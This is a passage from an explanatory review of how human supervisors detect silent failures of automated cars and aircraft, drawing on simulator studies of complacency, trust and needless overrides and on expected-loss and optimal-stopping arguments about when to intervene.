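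How quickly a failure develops can greatly affect whether and how soon pilots notice it. Gawron (2019), in *Is Something Wrong?*, reviewed studies of autopilot and instrument failures in flight simulators. When Beringer and Harris made an aircraft roll at 12 to 15 degrees per second, pilots responded within 1.1 to 4.9 seconds. When the attitude indicator drifted slowly, they took between 12.7 and 263 seconds. Vreuls and colleagues found that pilots missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot stopped working, but only 5 of 216 in which it steered the aircraft off at a quarter of a degree per second. An autopilot that stops working may cause little error for the pilot to notice until something else disturbs the aircraft.

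### Silent steering failures in a simulator

Mole and colleagues examined this systematically for steering. Twenty staff and students at the University of Leeds sat in a simulator with no physical motion. The simulated car followed a bend with an 80-metre radius on a 3-metre-wide road at about 29 km/h. Some seconds into each 15-second trial, the researchers added a constant error to the car's rate of turn, phasing it in over half a second so that no sudden change would reveal it. A real car might drift like this if it stopped detecting a lane boundary and followed another marking instead. The participants had to keep the car within the road edges, and they took over by pulling a paddle behind the steering wheel.

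The main measure was time to lane crossing, the time the car would need to reach the road edge if nobody acted. Reaction time alone is a poor guide to safety, because a two-second reaction that is ample for a slow drift is too late for a sharp one. At the moment of failure, the time to lane crossing ranged from 2.2 seconds, when the car stopped turning and went straight on, to 19.5 seconds. Mole and colleagues repeated four failure severities, with times to lane crossing between 2.2 and 9.6 seconds, and mixed in 24 others so that participants could not learn a few patterns. Each participant completed 192 trials and, in half of them, also listened for target letters in a stream of spoken letters.

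When a failure left participants more time before the road edge, they took longer to react but also kept a larger safety margin. Each extra second added about 0.36 seconds to the margin (95% interval 0.32 to 0.41), and drivers used up the other 0.64 before they reacted. On the fitted line, when a failure leaves 2.2 seconds, drivers respond after about 1.1, with 1.1 to spare. When it leaves 9.6 seconds, they respond after about 5.8, with 3.8 to spare. These results fit neither a fixed safety margin nor a fixed reaction time. With a fixed margin, drivers would always take over at the same time to lane crossing, however gentle the failure. With a fixed reaction time, each extra second would add a full second to the margin.

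Drivers responded to smaller errors when the errors had lasted longer, as accumulation would predict. But Mole and colleagues fitted a statistical description of the takeovers, not an accumulation model, so their data agree with the theory but do not test it against others.

Response times also varied a good deal. For failures of equal severity, the standard deviation was about 8% of the time to lane crossing when the failure began, so response times varied more when failures were gentler. About 61% of the variation in the model's predictions came from the same person responding differently from trial to trial, and about 35% came from differences between people. Selecting quick drivers would therefore leave most of the variation in place.

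Listening for letters cut the remaining margin by about 0.1 seconds. It also made the first steering correction about 12% smaller than in equally urgent takeovers without the task. The effect on detection fits older experiments by Wickens and Kessel, which Gawron also reviewed. Mental arithmetic made people worse at detecting failures while monitoring an automatic system, but a second tracking task, which occupied the hands, did not.

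The car left the road in only nine trials. To estimate the risk for other drivers, Mole and colleagues used the fitted model to simulate new drivers, and counted a takeover as too late if it came less than half a second before the car would have left the road. For failures that left two seconds, 1.3% of simulated takeovers were too late, rising to 4.4% when drivers also had the listening task. For failures that left more than four seconds, the figures were about 0.5% and 1.5%.

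These predictions are rough at both ends of the range. The half-second limit is an approximation, because one driver took over with 0.9 seconds left and still went off the road. For very gentle failures, the predicted risk stops falling, which Mole and colleagues consider implausible. This happens because, in the model, response times keep getting more varied as the available time increases. The trials ended too soon to show whether real drivers' response times vary that much.

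Mole and colleagues regard their estimates as a best case, since participants faced no traffic and had plenty of practice with failures. They cite a review in which unexpected takeover requests slowed drivers by about a second. With a second added to their own results, the car would leave the lane in more than 75% of failures in both of their road examples, a rural bend at 60 mph and a motorway bend at 70 mph. This extrapolates a long way from a simulator running at 29 km/h, and the lack of engine sound and motion may have slowed detection in the experiment. Still, the figure shows how little time a driver has to respond when a car stops steering on a fast bend.

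Signal detection theory gives another reason to expect slower responses on the road. Every trial contained a failure, so p was close to 1 and almost any sign of failure would have justified a takeover. In 2.5% of trials, participants took over before anything had gone wrong. A driver whose car fails once in a thousand closures should require much more evidence before taking over, and so will respond later even with full attention. Complacency, or watching the machine less than its reliability warrants, would add to the delay.

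### Showing what the car perceives and intends

A display might raise sensitivity by showing what the car has and hasn't detected. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Awareness to Intent* with 48 drivers and a head-up display that drew graphics over a simulated road. One group of twelve saw no graphics, a second saw coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected, a third saw a green line for the path the car planned over the next three to five seconds, and the fourth saw both the boxes and the line. Half of each group drove by day and half by night.

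Each driver met six silent failures. In three, the hazard, such as a construction zone, was in plain view. In the other three, it emerged from behind something, such as a parked car. The display gave no alarm, but it left out the box around the hazard, ran the planned path straight through the hazard, or did both. A driver approaching a construction zone and looking at the boxes would have to notice that one was missing, while the path would show the car heading into the closed lane.

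Drivers who saw the boxes rated their situation awareness (their grasp of what was happening and about to happen) 0.61 points higher than drivers without graphics did. Ratings averaged 5.2 and ranged from 2.3 to 7. Drivers who saw both the boxes and the path gave ratings 0.45 points lower than those who saw only the boxes, perhaps because the display was cluttered. The path had more effect on trust, raising it by 15.5 points on its own and by 20.8 with the boxes, against an average of 45.7.

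None of the displays had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over or how early they did so. Wang and colleagues argue that the displays had an indirect effect by raising situation awareness, which led to more takeovers. For the boxes, this standardised indirect effect was small, at 0.18 on taking over and 0.07 on taking over early. The drivers also rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew how it had gone, so a successful takeover may also have raised their ratings. But the experiment had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the display, so the lack of a significant direct effect is weak evidence that the displays do nothing.

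Road conditions made a bigger difference. Drivers took over about 1.06 seconds earlier when the hazard was in plain view and about 0.59 seconds later at night. These are large differences, given that the average lead time was only 1.1 seconds. In their discussion, Wang and colleagues write that night driving raised situation awareness, but they estimated it to be 0.25 points lower at night.

The rise in trust could be a problem because a driver who trusts the car more may require stronger evidence before overriding it. Showing the planned path could therefore raise the driver's criterion for intervening without improving sensitivity to failures. Wang and colleagues did not find that the path delayed takeovers, but it raised trust in a car that had just failed six times.

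### Feeling the machine's commands

Engineers have long disagreed about whether people detect failures better with their hands on the controls. In the studies Gawron reviewed, Kessel and Wickens repeatedly found that people detected failures faster and more accurately when they tracked a moving target themselves than when they watched a machine do it. In Ephrath and Curry's study, by contrast, 15 professional pilots landing a simulated aircraft missed failures only when they were flying the affected axis by hand. Rouse suggested that manual control helps when it supplies useful cues and leaves enough attention to use them. This could explain both results, since landing an aircraft is much harder than tracking a target. Detection did not get worse when Kessel and Wickens removed the joystick's resistance, although the feel of the controls had seemed a likely source of the cues.

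A supervisor could in principle feel the machine's commands without controlling anything. This would give the supervisor more time, because a steering wheel turns before the car changes direction. *Embodied Supervision* (Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie, 2024) tested the idea with ten people who watched a cursor and three moving targets on a screen. A hidden operator made the cursor follow one target at a time, switching between them, and the participants had to identify which target the operator was following. When they rested a hand on a joystick that moved with the operator's, they were right 88.3% of the time, with an average delay of 0.49 seconds. The figures were 84.7% and 0.56 seconds when they could only see the joystick move, and 86.6% and 0.61 seconds when it stayed still.

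Feeling the joystick led to significantly better accuracy than seeing a distracting visual copy of it. This was the only significant difference in accuracy, so the experiment did not establish that feeling the joystick is better than having no copy at all. The task is close to one part of the driver's problem, judging whether the car is aiming for the open lane, but it did not involve detecting a failure, and a person stood in for the machine.

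Studies of actual silent failures have mostly used haptic shared control, in which the driver and the automation both apply force to the same wheel or pedal. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, put 24 drivers in a virtual-reality simulator and had them overtake slower traffic at 50 km/h. In every automated trial, the car failed to detect a motorcyclist and steered towards them. Each driver tried both shared control and traded control, in which the car steered alone until the driver turned the wheel hard enough to take over completely.

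Drivers reacted 1.33 standard deviations sooner under shared control than under traded control. This probably overstates the benefit, because George and colleagues timed the reaction differently in each mode. For shared control, they used the moment when the driver's force began to oppose the car's, and for traded control, they used the moment when the driver gained authority. A driver who is already steering can begin to oppose the car without having noticed a failure. The shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist, which is easier to compare, was 0.35 standard deviations longer under shared control, a modest but significant gain. Drivers who reacted later tended to report more control over the car, so feeling in control is a poor sign that a driver detected the failure promptly.

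A similar experiment with an accelerator pedal produced larger differences. Koerten, Abbink and Zgonnikov (2022), in *Haptic Shared Control for Dissipating Phantom Traffic Jams*, had 24 drivers follow other cars around a simulated ring road for eight minutes, then made the system lose track of the car in front. Under full automation, the car accelerated towards the one in front, and five drivers crashed. With haptic control, drivers pressed the pedal themselves while its stiffness changed to suggest a speed, and none crashed. The difference in crashes was not quite significant (p = 0.07), but the smallest gap to the car in front was significantly larger with the haptic pedal.

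The pedal may have helped without improving detection. When the system failed, the pedal became easier to press, but the car accelerated only if the driver pressed it, so the error could do no harm unless the driver acted on it. Koerten and colleagues also measured the pedal's disadvantage in ordinary driving. The experiment began in a traffic jam that the automation was meant to clear. Full automation cleared it in all 24 runs and let more cars through per minute, while drivers with the haptic pedal cleared it in 22.

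## Why supervisors miss failures and why they override needlessly

Participants in experiments on silent failures usually watch closely because failures are frequent. A driver on an ordinary commute has no reason to expect one, and the car may have handled hundreds of lane closures without trouble. This driver can miss an obvious failure, but may also take over when the car is driving well. Trust contributes to both errors, but other factors can cause either one even when the driver's trust is about right.

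### Fading attention, misplaced attention and a poor grasp of the situation

Suppose three drivers all fail to respond when the car doesn't slow for the cones. The first has been looking at an empty road for an hour, and her mind has wandered. Psychologists call this vigilance decline, in which people get worse at noticing rare events the longer they watch. The second is reading a message because the car handled the last forty closures and he assumes it will handle this one. If he checks less often than the car's real reliability warrants, he is complacent. The third looks up in time to see the cones, but doesn't know whether the car has begun to change lanes or whether a lorry is alongside. She has lost situation awareness, so she has to work out what is happening before she can act.

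A supervisor can have all three problems at once, but they need different remedies. Rest might restore the first driver's attention but would not help the second, who is wide awake.

Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) tested vigilance decline using an automated system that failed only once in a session. People doing several tasks were less likely to notice the failure if it came late in the session than if it came early. Each participant provided only one hit or miss, so the estimates are coarse, but the design is closer to a driver's situation than a test with a failure every minute.

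Drowsiness can set in quickly when a car drives well. In *Take the Wheel*, Mok, Johns and colleagues (2016) put 40 adults in a driving simulator with about 12 minutes of automated driving. The car stayed exactly in the middle of its lane for half of them, while for the other half it wove within the lane four times, for ten seconds each. Ten of the 20 people in the steady car showed signs of sleepiness, and eight of those closed their eyes for more than a second. In the weaving car, five people yawned and nobody closed their eyes that long. The researchers had taken away the participants' phones, so boredom may have had a stronger effect than it would on the road, where a bored driver is more likely to pick one up.

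Evidence from partly automated cars is less consistent than these results suggest. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) is a meta-analysis undertaken because earlier studies disagreed. Some had found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Studies of how often drivers look away from the road also conflicted. Recent driving research therefore only partly supports the idea that automation makes every supervisor inattentive.

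### The experiment on constant and variable reliability

Laboratory evidence for complacency is stronger. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people do a simple flight simulation on a PC for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored for malfunctions. For some participants, the system always caught the same share of malfunctions. For others, its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. Participants whose system had constant reliability were much worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed.

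*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on an experiment of this kind with 24 adults. The automated system watched four gauges, and 16 malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. Normally a red light came on and the system corrected the fault within four seconds. When the system failed, the failure was silent in the strict sense, because a green "OK" light stayed on. The person had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had moved off centre and press a key.

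In the constant groups, the system caught the same number of the 16 malfunctions in every block, either 14 or 9. In the variable groups, it alternated between those two levels. Detection by the constant and variable groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but it did in all eleven that followed. People with the variable system were soon catching more than 80% of its failures, while detection in the constant groups stayed low. In the last two blocks, the researchers switched the automation off. The constant groups then improved, but still did worse than the variable groups.

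Parasuraman and colleagues could rule out several other explanations. All the groups had detected malfunctions about equally well when they did the whole job by hand. The variable groups did not gain accuracy by responding more slowly, and their steering and fuel management were no worse. So the people with the constant system could apparently have noticed more failures without neglecting anything else.

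Surprisingly, people did no better with the poor constant system, which missed 7 faults in 16, than with the good one, even though they had plenty of reason to watch and plenty of practice. Parasuraman and colleagues thought that people form a fixed opinion of a machine early on when its behaviour never changes, which would explain why consistency mattered when the level of reliability did not. A driver whose car handles every lane closure in the same smooth way may form such an opinion within the first week.

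Competing tasks seem to be necessary for the effect. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that when monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether reliability was constant or variable. Vigilance decline alone could hardly explain this, since people who only watch should be the most bored. The results are consistent with people who have other work deciding, perhaps without noticing, that the monitoring needs no attention. In a car, the other task is usually using a phone or having a conversation.

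### When infrequent checking is the right choice

Missing a failure doesn't prove that someone was complacent. Moray and Inagaki (2000), quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, object that calling behaviour complacent means blaming the operator for failing to detect signals. They argue that a supervisor with several things to watch has to divide attention among them, and should look less often at the ones that seldom go wrong. Even a supervisor who divides attention perfectly will miss whatever happens between glances. To show complacency, an investigator must therefore show that the person checked less often than the best possible supervisor would have.

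A simple calculation makes the point. Suppose that each glance at the machine costs g in lost attention to other things, that failures begin at an average rate of r per second, and that an unnoticed failure does damage d per second. A supervisor who checks every T seconds will notice a failure T/2 seconds after it starts, on average. The average cost per second is then

g/T + r × d × T/2

and the best interval is T = √(2g / (r × d)). If failures become a hundred times rarer, the best interval becomes ten times longer. A supervisor who was right to look every two seconds should now look every twenty.

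That result depends on damage building up gradually, as it might when a chemical plant drifts off its settings. A driver approaching cones has a deadline instead. If the closed lane is visible for ten seconds, a driver who looks up every twenty seconds will see it in time on at most half of all approaches. Looking up every forty seconds halves both the effort and the number of failures caught. Reliability therefore affects only whether glances are worth making, and if they are, the driver should look up at least every ten seconds.

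The value of a glance at the road depends on how much harm a crash would do. Suppose the car fails once in a hundred hours, and we count a takeover as a loss of 20 and a crash as a loss of 1000. The chance that a failure starts in any ten seconds is about 0.000028, so one glance is worth about 0.028, which may not be enough to make a driver put down an interesting message. But if the car might hit a pedestrian and the loss is 1,000,000, each glance is worth about 28, more than the loss from a takeover. The case for looking away is therefore much stronger for a supervisor of slow industrial equipment than for a driver in a town.

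*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies this kind of reasoning to flight-simulation tasks like those of Parasuraman and his colleagues. It assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and finds the strategy with the lowest penalty. The best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, as in the deadline calculation when checking is worthwhile. In previously published data, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than they could have. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient.

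These results partly support Moray and Inagaki. People with constant automation fell short of the best strategy, and the variable groups' results suggest that they could have done better without giving up much. But slow learning about how to divide attention may have contributed as much as too much trust. The instructions probably also contributed, because participants heard that monitoring was automated and that they should concentrate on the other two tasks. Everyone received those instructions, so they can't explain the difference between groups, but they may explain why detection was so poor overall.

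Trust does seem to matter in cars. In *Explicit behaviors affected by driver's trust in a driving automation system* (2019), drivers used adaptive cruise control in dangerous events it could not handle and reported whether they trusted it completely, moderately or not at all. The researchers scored these answers 2, 1 and 0 and added up the scores over each event. Drivers who crashed generally had higher totals and braked later than those who did not, with one exception. This is a correlation in a small experiment. Totals also grow with the length of the event, so unless every event lasted equally long, a driver who waited longer to brake could have a higher total for that reason alone.

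### Checking and still missing the error

A supervisor can also make mistakes when a machine raises an alert but gives the wrong explanation. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied this with a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system automatically controlled oxygen, pressure, temperature and other conditions, and participants had to deal with its faults. When a fault occurred, an automated aid gave a diagnosis. To check it, participants had to click on the relevant readings, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds. The researchers could see exactly what people had checked, which is rarely possible with a driver glancing at a road.

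In earlier experiments with the same kind of task, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not checked every reading they needed, and few people who did a full check made the error.

Manzey and colleagues found that some people checked the readings and still followed the aid's wrong advice. A few discounted readings that contradicted the aid, perhaps because they assumed the aid was more likely to be right. Others seem to have opened the right readings without taking in what they showed. This matters for cars because carmakers often judge a driver's attention by tracking their eyes. A driver can look straight at the cones and not register that the car is still accelerating.

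Their first experiment, with 56 engineering students, compared three aids. One gave only a diagnosis, another also listed the necessary actions, and the most automated one carried out those actions once the person approved them. Insufficient checking occurred with all three aids, but trouble returning to manual work after the aid broke down occurred only with the most automated one. Complacency and loss of manual performance therefore do not always go together, and a design that fixes one may not fix the other.

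Some evidence points the other way. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Lorenz and others in which people with a more automated aid spent more time checking its diagnoses. This aid acted by itself unless the person vetoed it within a fixed time. The deadline may have prompted the extra checking, and practice effects make the comparison hard to interpret.

### What happens to the supervisor as automation increases

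Single experiments like these are small, and their results conflict. In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 such experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, they ranked the versions from least to most automated and used Kendall's tau to measure how closely that ranking matched the ranking of people's results. Tau is 1 if results always improve with more automation, −1 if they always get worse, and 0 if there is no consistent pattern.

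While the automation worked, more of it was associated with better performance on the main task (average tau = 0.51). After it failed and people had to do the task themselves, more automation was associated with worse performance (−0.34). Situation awareness also fell as automation increased (−0.29), and workload tended to fall too, though less consistently. The harm was most likely to appear when automation chose the action as well as helping people understand the situation. A Level 2 car that picks its own speed and steering is therefore riskier in this respect than a car that only outlines hazards on the windscreen.

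This evidence is weaker than its frequent use might suggest. The tests for the two harmful effects were one-sided, with p-values of 0.031 and 0.049, and neither effect would have been significant at the usual 5% level in a two-sided test. Only some of the 18 experiments measured what happened after a breakdown. Rankings show only the direction of a change, so a designer can't use them to predict whether performance would get slightly or disastrously worse. The results after a breakdown concern people who had to resume the work, so they may be of little help in judging whether people would have noticed a silent failure.

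In a response to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the 18 studies were chosen by reasonable criteria but doubt that such data can predict performance in complex workplaces. They think complex technical systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways nobody can deduce from small experiments. A car in mixed traffic is probably more complex than a laboratory task but less complex than a nuclear control room.

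Short periods of automation may do little harm to later manual performance. In another experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues automated one of three tasks for ten minutes and then returned it to the participant. They found no lasting loss of performance compared with people who had never had the automation. While supervising, however, participants reported only half of the small deviations in automated steering and a quarter of those in automated fuel management. The researchers did not ask about deviations after every block, so that participants would not hunt for them.

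### Cognitive lockup

A supervisor who is fully alert and distrusts the machine can still miss a failure because another failure has all of their attention. Researchers call this cognitive lockup. *The effect of a priori probability and complexity on decision making* (Kerstholt et al., 1996) examined it in a simulated ship. Participants supervised four independent subsystems and had to correct any that deviated from normal. To choose the right correction, they first had to find the cause by requesting more information. The researchers varied how many disturbances happened at once and how often each subsystem went wrong.

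While diagnosing one disturbance, participants generally stopped monitoring the other subsystems. When another fault appeared, they tended to continue the diagnosis, even though they could have stabilised the new fault first to gain more time for diagnosis. Participants' strategies and quality of reasoning varied widely, so lockup is a tendency that some supervisors avoid.

Stabilising a fault is much quicker than diagnosing it, so it can be worth interrupting one diagnosis to make a second fault safe. Suppose the diagnosis needs another 60 seconds, and the second fault will cause serious damage in 30. If the supervisor can make the second fault safe in five seconds, the diagnosis finishes five seconds late and the damage is prevented. Finishing one job before starting another is often sensible, since an interrupted person can forget where they were. But a supervisor who doesn't look up from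 the first fault can't weigh the delay against the damage.

A driver can be distracted in a similar way. If the car shows an unfamiliar sensor warning, the driver may start reading it or searching a menu, and be looking at the screen when the cones come into view. Although the driver is working hard on a real problem, the car is as unsupervised as it would be if the driver were complacent.

### When self-confidence exceeds trust

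An intervention that proves unnecessary can still have been the right decision, because the best threshold for intervening allows many false alarms when a crash would do serious harm. An override is needless in a stronger sense if what the supervisor knew did not justify it, or if the supervisor was more likely than the machine to cause an accident.

In the early 1990s, Lee and Moray used a simulated pasteurisation plant to study how people choose between manual and automatic control. People tended to use the automation when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves, and manual control otherwise. They also had individual preferences for one or the other. After the same fault in the automation, one operator might therefore switch to manual control while another, with little confidence in their own skill, kept using the automation.

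This comparison is quite a good rule of thumb. Trust should reflect the chance that the machine fails, and self-confidence the chance that the person makes a mistake after taking over. If the inconvenience of a takeover is small, comparing those two chances is close to comparing expected losses. But either trust or self-confidence can be wrong. Suppose a car would mishandle one lane closure in 1,000, and its driver would mishandle one in 200 but believes the figure is one in 10,000. With a loss of 1,000 for a crash, leaving the car in control has an expected loss of 1 and taking over has an expected loss of 5. The driver thinks taking over reduces the expected loss to 0.1, and so takes over every time.

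The opposite mistake showed up among older drivers in a second experiment by Mok and colleagues. Twenty people aged 60 to 77 rode in the car that wove within its lane. Only six intervened, though all said afterwards that they had noticed the poor driving. On a five-point scale, they rated the car's driving at 3.65 on average and their own at 2.80. Many had found the simulator's steering difficult, so their low opinion of their own driving was probably accurate there. On the road, where they have decades of practice, it might lead them to leave a failing car alone.

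Trust can also change even when reliability stays the same, as happened when Wang and colleagues' display showed drivers the car's planned path. According to Lee and Moray's account, this change in trust should make people more willing to leave the car in control.

### Rejecting an aid that performs better

Parasuraman and Riley called neglecting automation that would help "disuse". Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) found a clear case of it in a task where students looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs. An automated aid also judged each photograph. Afterwards, the students chose whether to base their reward on their own answers or the aid's. Most chose their own, even when they had learned that the aid made fewer errors.

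Dzindolet and colleagues suggested that people expect automation to be almost perfect, so they notice and remember its mistakes. People forgive their own mistakes more easily, partly because they know why they made them. The same group later found that students trusted an aid more when they were told why it might go wrong. Such explanations can reduce disuse, but they can also lead people to trust an unreliable aid.

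In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, failures of the aid affected people more than good experience with it did, which gives some support to this account. Some of that imbalance is rational. If a car has failed once in 1,000 closures, one more success hardly changes its estimated failure rate, while one more failure almost doubles it, so a driver has reason to be more careful after a failure. But at two failures in 1,000, the expected loss per closure is still only 2, compared with at least 20 for taking over, so a driver who now steers through every closure by hand has overreacted.

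The students had already seen how their own answers compared with the aid's, but drivers almost never get such figures, so a driver who ignores a better machine may not know that it is better.

### Drivers who step in without being asked

*When Do Drivers Intervene In Autonomous Driving?* (Kumar, Akash and colleagues, 2023) poses the general question, and simulator studies suggest several motives besides fear of a crash. *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes an experiment in which drivers followed another vehicle towards roadworks in the left lane of a motorway-like road. They could take over whenever they preferred to drive, but they then had to give up their non-driving task, because doing it while steering by hand counted as unsafe. A display showed whether they were on schedule, and they earned a cash bonus for completing the drive successfully.

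The researchers used these drives to fit a model that predicts when a driver will take over, based partly on how differently the car and the driver follow the vehicle ahead. If the model is right, a driver who likes a short gap may take over from a car that leaves a long one, even though the car is safe. A carmaker could prevent some needless overrides by making the car drive more like its owner, but a more familiar style might also reassure the owner when something is wrong.

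Drivers may also take over because they give up very little by doing so. In the first experiment by Mok and colleagues, every driver could switch the automation off with a button on the steering wheel. Half of them also had an option the researchers called influence. Holding the wheel for half a second gave them control until they let go, and then the automation resumed. The table shows how many people intervened at least once while the car was weaving, including the younger and older drivers from the second experiment.

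| Drivers | Full takeover only | Takeover or influence |
|---|---|---|
| Adults, mostly students | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| High-school students | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Seniors | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Many adults in the takeover-only group said the car was not driving badly enough to justify turning it off. Adults who could influence the car corrected it readily. The physical effort was similar, and a driver holding the wheel had full control of steering and speed in either case. The groups differed mainly in whether people thought they were nudging the car or taking back all of the driving. Under the expected-loss rule, influence seems to reduce the expected loss from intervening, which lowers the threshold for doing so.

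The groups were too small to be sure of this. Mok and colleagues reported a p-value of 0.05 for the adults, but Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups better, gives about 0.14. Across all three age groups, 19 of 30 people intervened with the extra option and 14 of 30 without it, a difference that chance could easily produce. The researchers had also told all participants that they were helping to train the car and should let it do most of the driving, which probably discouraged interventions in every group.

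Four of the five adults in the takeover-only group who intervened began by grabbing the steering wheel, which had no effect. One participant in the second experiment turned it almost 90 degrees and held it there while the car carried on. If a car doesn't respond to the wheel, an attempt to intervene can fail regardless of the driver's judgement.

It is debatable whether correcting a weaving car is needless. The car never left its lane and returned to normal within ten seconds, so it was not going to crash. But the weaving made people uncomfortable, and a brief nudge can stop it with little effort. However, drivers who had this extra option rated the automated mode as less safe, probably because the car made sharp corrections when they let go.

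In other experiments, the car warns of a hazard and the driver chooses whether to take over. In *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (2021), the simulated car sounded an alarm and displayed the type of hazard as it approached a pedestrian, an obstacle or a truck. If the driver did nothing, the car handled the incident itself. A takeover in such a test reflects the driver's trust or preference more than any failure of the car, although a driver could reasonably take the alarm as a sign of trouble.

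Time pressure and high stakes seem to make these choices worse. *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (2025) covers several studies of how drivers decide whether to take over when an automated car makes a suggestion. In one study, participants had 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5 seconds to respond while avoiding a collision, overtaking or choosing a route. Their decisions tended to be less rational when time was short or when the possible gains and losses were large, and they said they most needed help in these cases. This result does not separate missed interventions from needless ones. Mole and colleagues' drivers also took about 1.1 seconds to respond to the sharpest steering failures, so some of the apparently irrational choices under the 0.5-second limit may have come from people who had not had time to choose.

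## Intervening early or waiting for more evidence

A driver who can't tell whether the car has registered the cones can wait another second before deciding. By then the car may have indicated, begun to slow or done neither, and the driver will know more about whether to intervene. But the cones will be 30 metres closer, so a takeover will be less likely to succeed. Waiting therefore improves the driver's estimate of p, the probability of failure, but raises h, the chance that an intervention fails to avert the loss.

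### What a delay is worth

Suppose p = 0.1, L = 1000 and c = 20, and h = 0.01 if the driver takes over now. Taking over now has an expected loss of 20 + 0.1 × 0.01 × 1000 = 21, compared with 100 for leaving the car alone. If these were the only options, the driver should take over.

Now suppose that the driver will know for certain in two seconds whether the car is failing, and will take over only if it is. Nine times out of ten, the car copes and nothing is lost. Otherwise, the driver pays the cost of the takeover and faces whatever h has become, so the expected loss of waiting is

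0.1 × (20 + 1000h)

If h has risen only to 0.05, the loss from waiting is 7, a third of the loss from taking over immediately. If h has risen to 0.4, the loss from waiting is 42, twice the loss from taking over immediately. The two losses are equal when h is 0.19. So the driver may still do better to wait, even though p is about five times the threshold for intervening.

Writing h₁ for the value now and h₂ for the value after the delay, waiting is better when

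h₂ − h₁ < (1 − p)c / (pL)

Waiting saves c when the car would have coped, but adds h₂ − h₁ to the chance of a crash when the car is failing. The table shows how much h can rise before waiting becomes the worse choice, with c still at 20.

| Probability of failure (p) | Largest acceptable rise, L = 1000 | Largest acceptable rise, L = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.065 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.018 |
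| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

A driver with a slight doubt and moderate stakes can wait a long time before intervening. When failure is as likely as not, almost any loss of control over the outcome is reason enough not to wait. The same is true at lower probabilities if the possible crash is serious enough.

### Evidence that leaves some doubt

Two more seconds of watching will seldom give the driver certainty. Suppose the driver instead sees the imperfect cue from the earlier example, the car not slowing, which occurs in 95% of failures and 5% of normal approaches. If the driver takes over only when the cue appears, and h has risen to 0.05, the expected loss rises from 7 to about 12.6, mostly because in some failures the car slows normally and the driver is wrongly reassured. Waiting is still better than taking over at once, but the break-even value of h falls from 0.19 to about 0.14.

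With weaker evidence, waiting can be pointless. If the cue appears in 80% of failures and 20% of normal approaches, its absence reduces p only from 0.1 to 0.027. This is still above the threshold of about 0.021, so the driver should take over whether or not the cue appears. Waiting raises the expected loss from 21 to 25 and cannot change the decision. A supervisor who wants to wait should be able to say what observation would make intervening unnecessary.

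### Waiting one step at a time

At each moment, a driver supervising an automated car can intervene or wait for more evidence. Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem, because the driver has to choose when to stop collecting evidence and act. The usual way to solve it is to work backwards from the last moment when a takeover could help. At that moment, the driver compares intervening with leaving the car alone. One step earlier, the driver compares the expected loss from intervening immediately with the expected loss from waiting and then making the better choice. The same comparison is repeated for each earlier step, back to the present.

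Suppose the driver can look twice more, and h rises from 0.01 to 0.05 at the first look and 0.4 at the second. Each look provides the 95%/5% cue, and for simplicity we treat the two looks as independent.

If the cue appears at the first look, p rises to 0.68. The expected loss is then 54 for taking over and 291 for waiting for the second look, so the driver should take over. If the cue doesn't appear, p falls to 0.006, and the expected loss is about 20 for taking over, 5.8 for ignoring the car from then on, and 3.6 for continuing to watch. If the cue then appears at the second look, p returns to 0.1, and the driver should intervene even if h is 0.4. The whole plan has an expected loss of 10.7, compared with 12.6 when the driver looks only once.

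The best time to intervene therefore depends on what the driver sees and how quickly the chance of recovery is shrinking. *Anticipatory Robot Goalkeeping via Monotone Optimal Stopping* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to a four-legged robot goalkeeper that has to start moving before it knows where a shot will go. The method estimates the value of starting now minus the value of waiting for one more observation, and the robot starts as soon as this difference is no longer negative. It also includes a physical constraint that, all else being equal, greater urgency can't make waiting more attractive.

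They compared several ways of deciding when to start a save, using the same trained controller to make the save each time. The table gives the percentage of simulated shots saved. In a reversal, the early signs point to the wrong target.

| When the robot starts | All types of shot | Far edges of the goal | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the kick | 35.0 | 4.8 | 32.4 |
| A fixed second earlier | 62.4 | 58.9 | 29.4 |
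| When confident enough of the target | 60.7 | 47.2 | 43.8 |
| When starting is worth at least as much as waiting | 74.4 | 63.0 | 66.5 |

The fixed early start did well on distant shots but badly on reversals. Waiting for confidence helped with reversals, but the robot then reached fewer distant shots. Confidence gives no information about how far the robot still has to travel, just as p alone gives no information about h.

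Here the robot chose when to make its own move, and no person supervised it. It could also change direction after starting, so an early start did not commit it to one side of the goal. Moving from the beginning and correcting as needed saved 66.6% of shots, more than the fixed early start or the confidence rule. Easing off the accelerator gives a driver a similar advantage because it preserves some chance of recovery while the driver finds out whether the car has detected the cones.

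### The double bind in air traffic control

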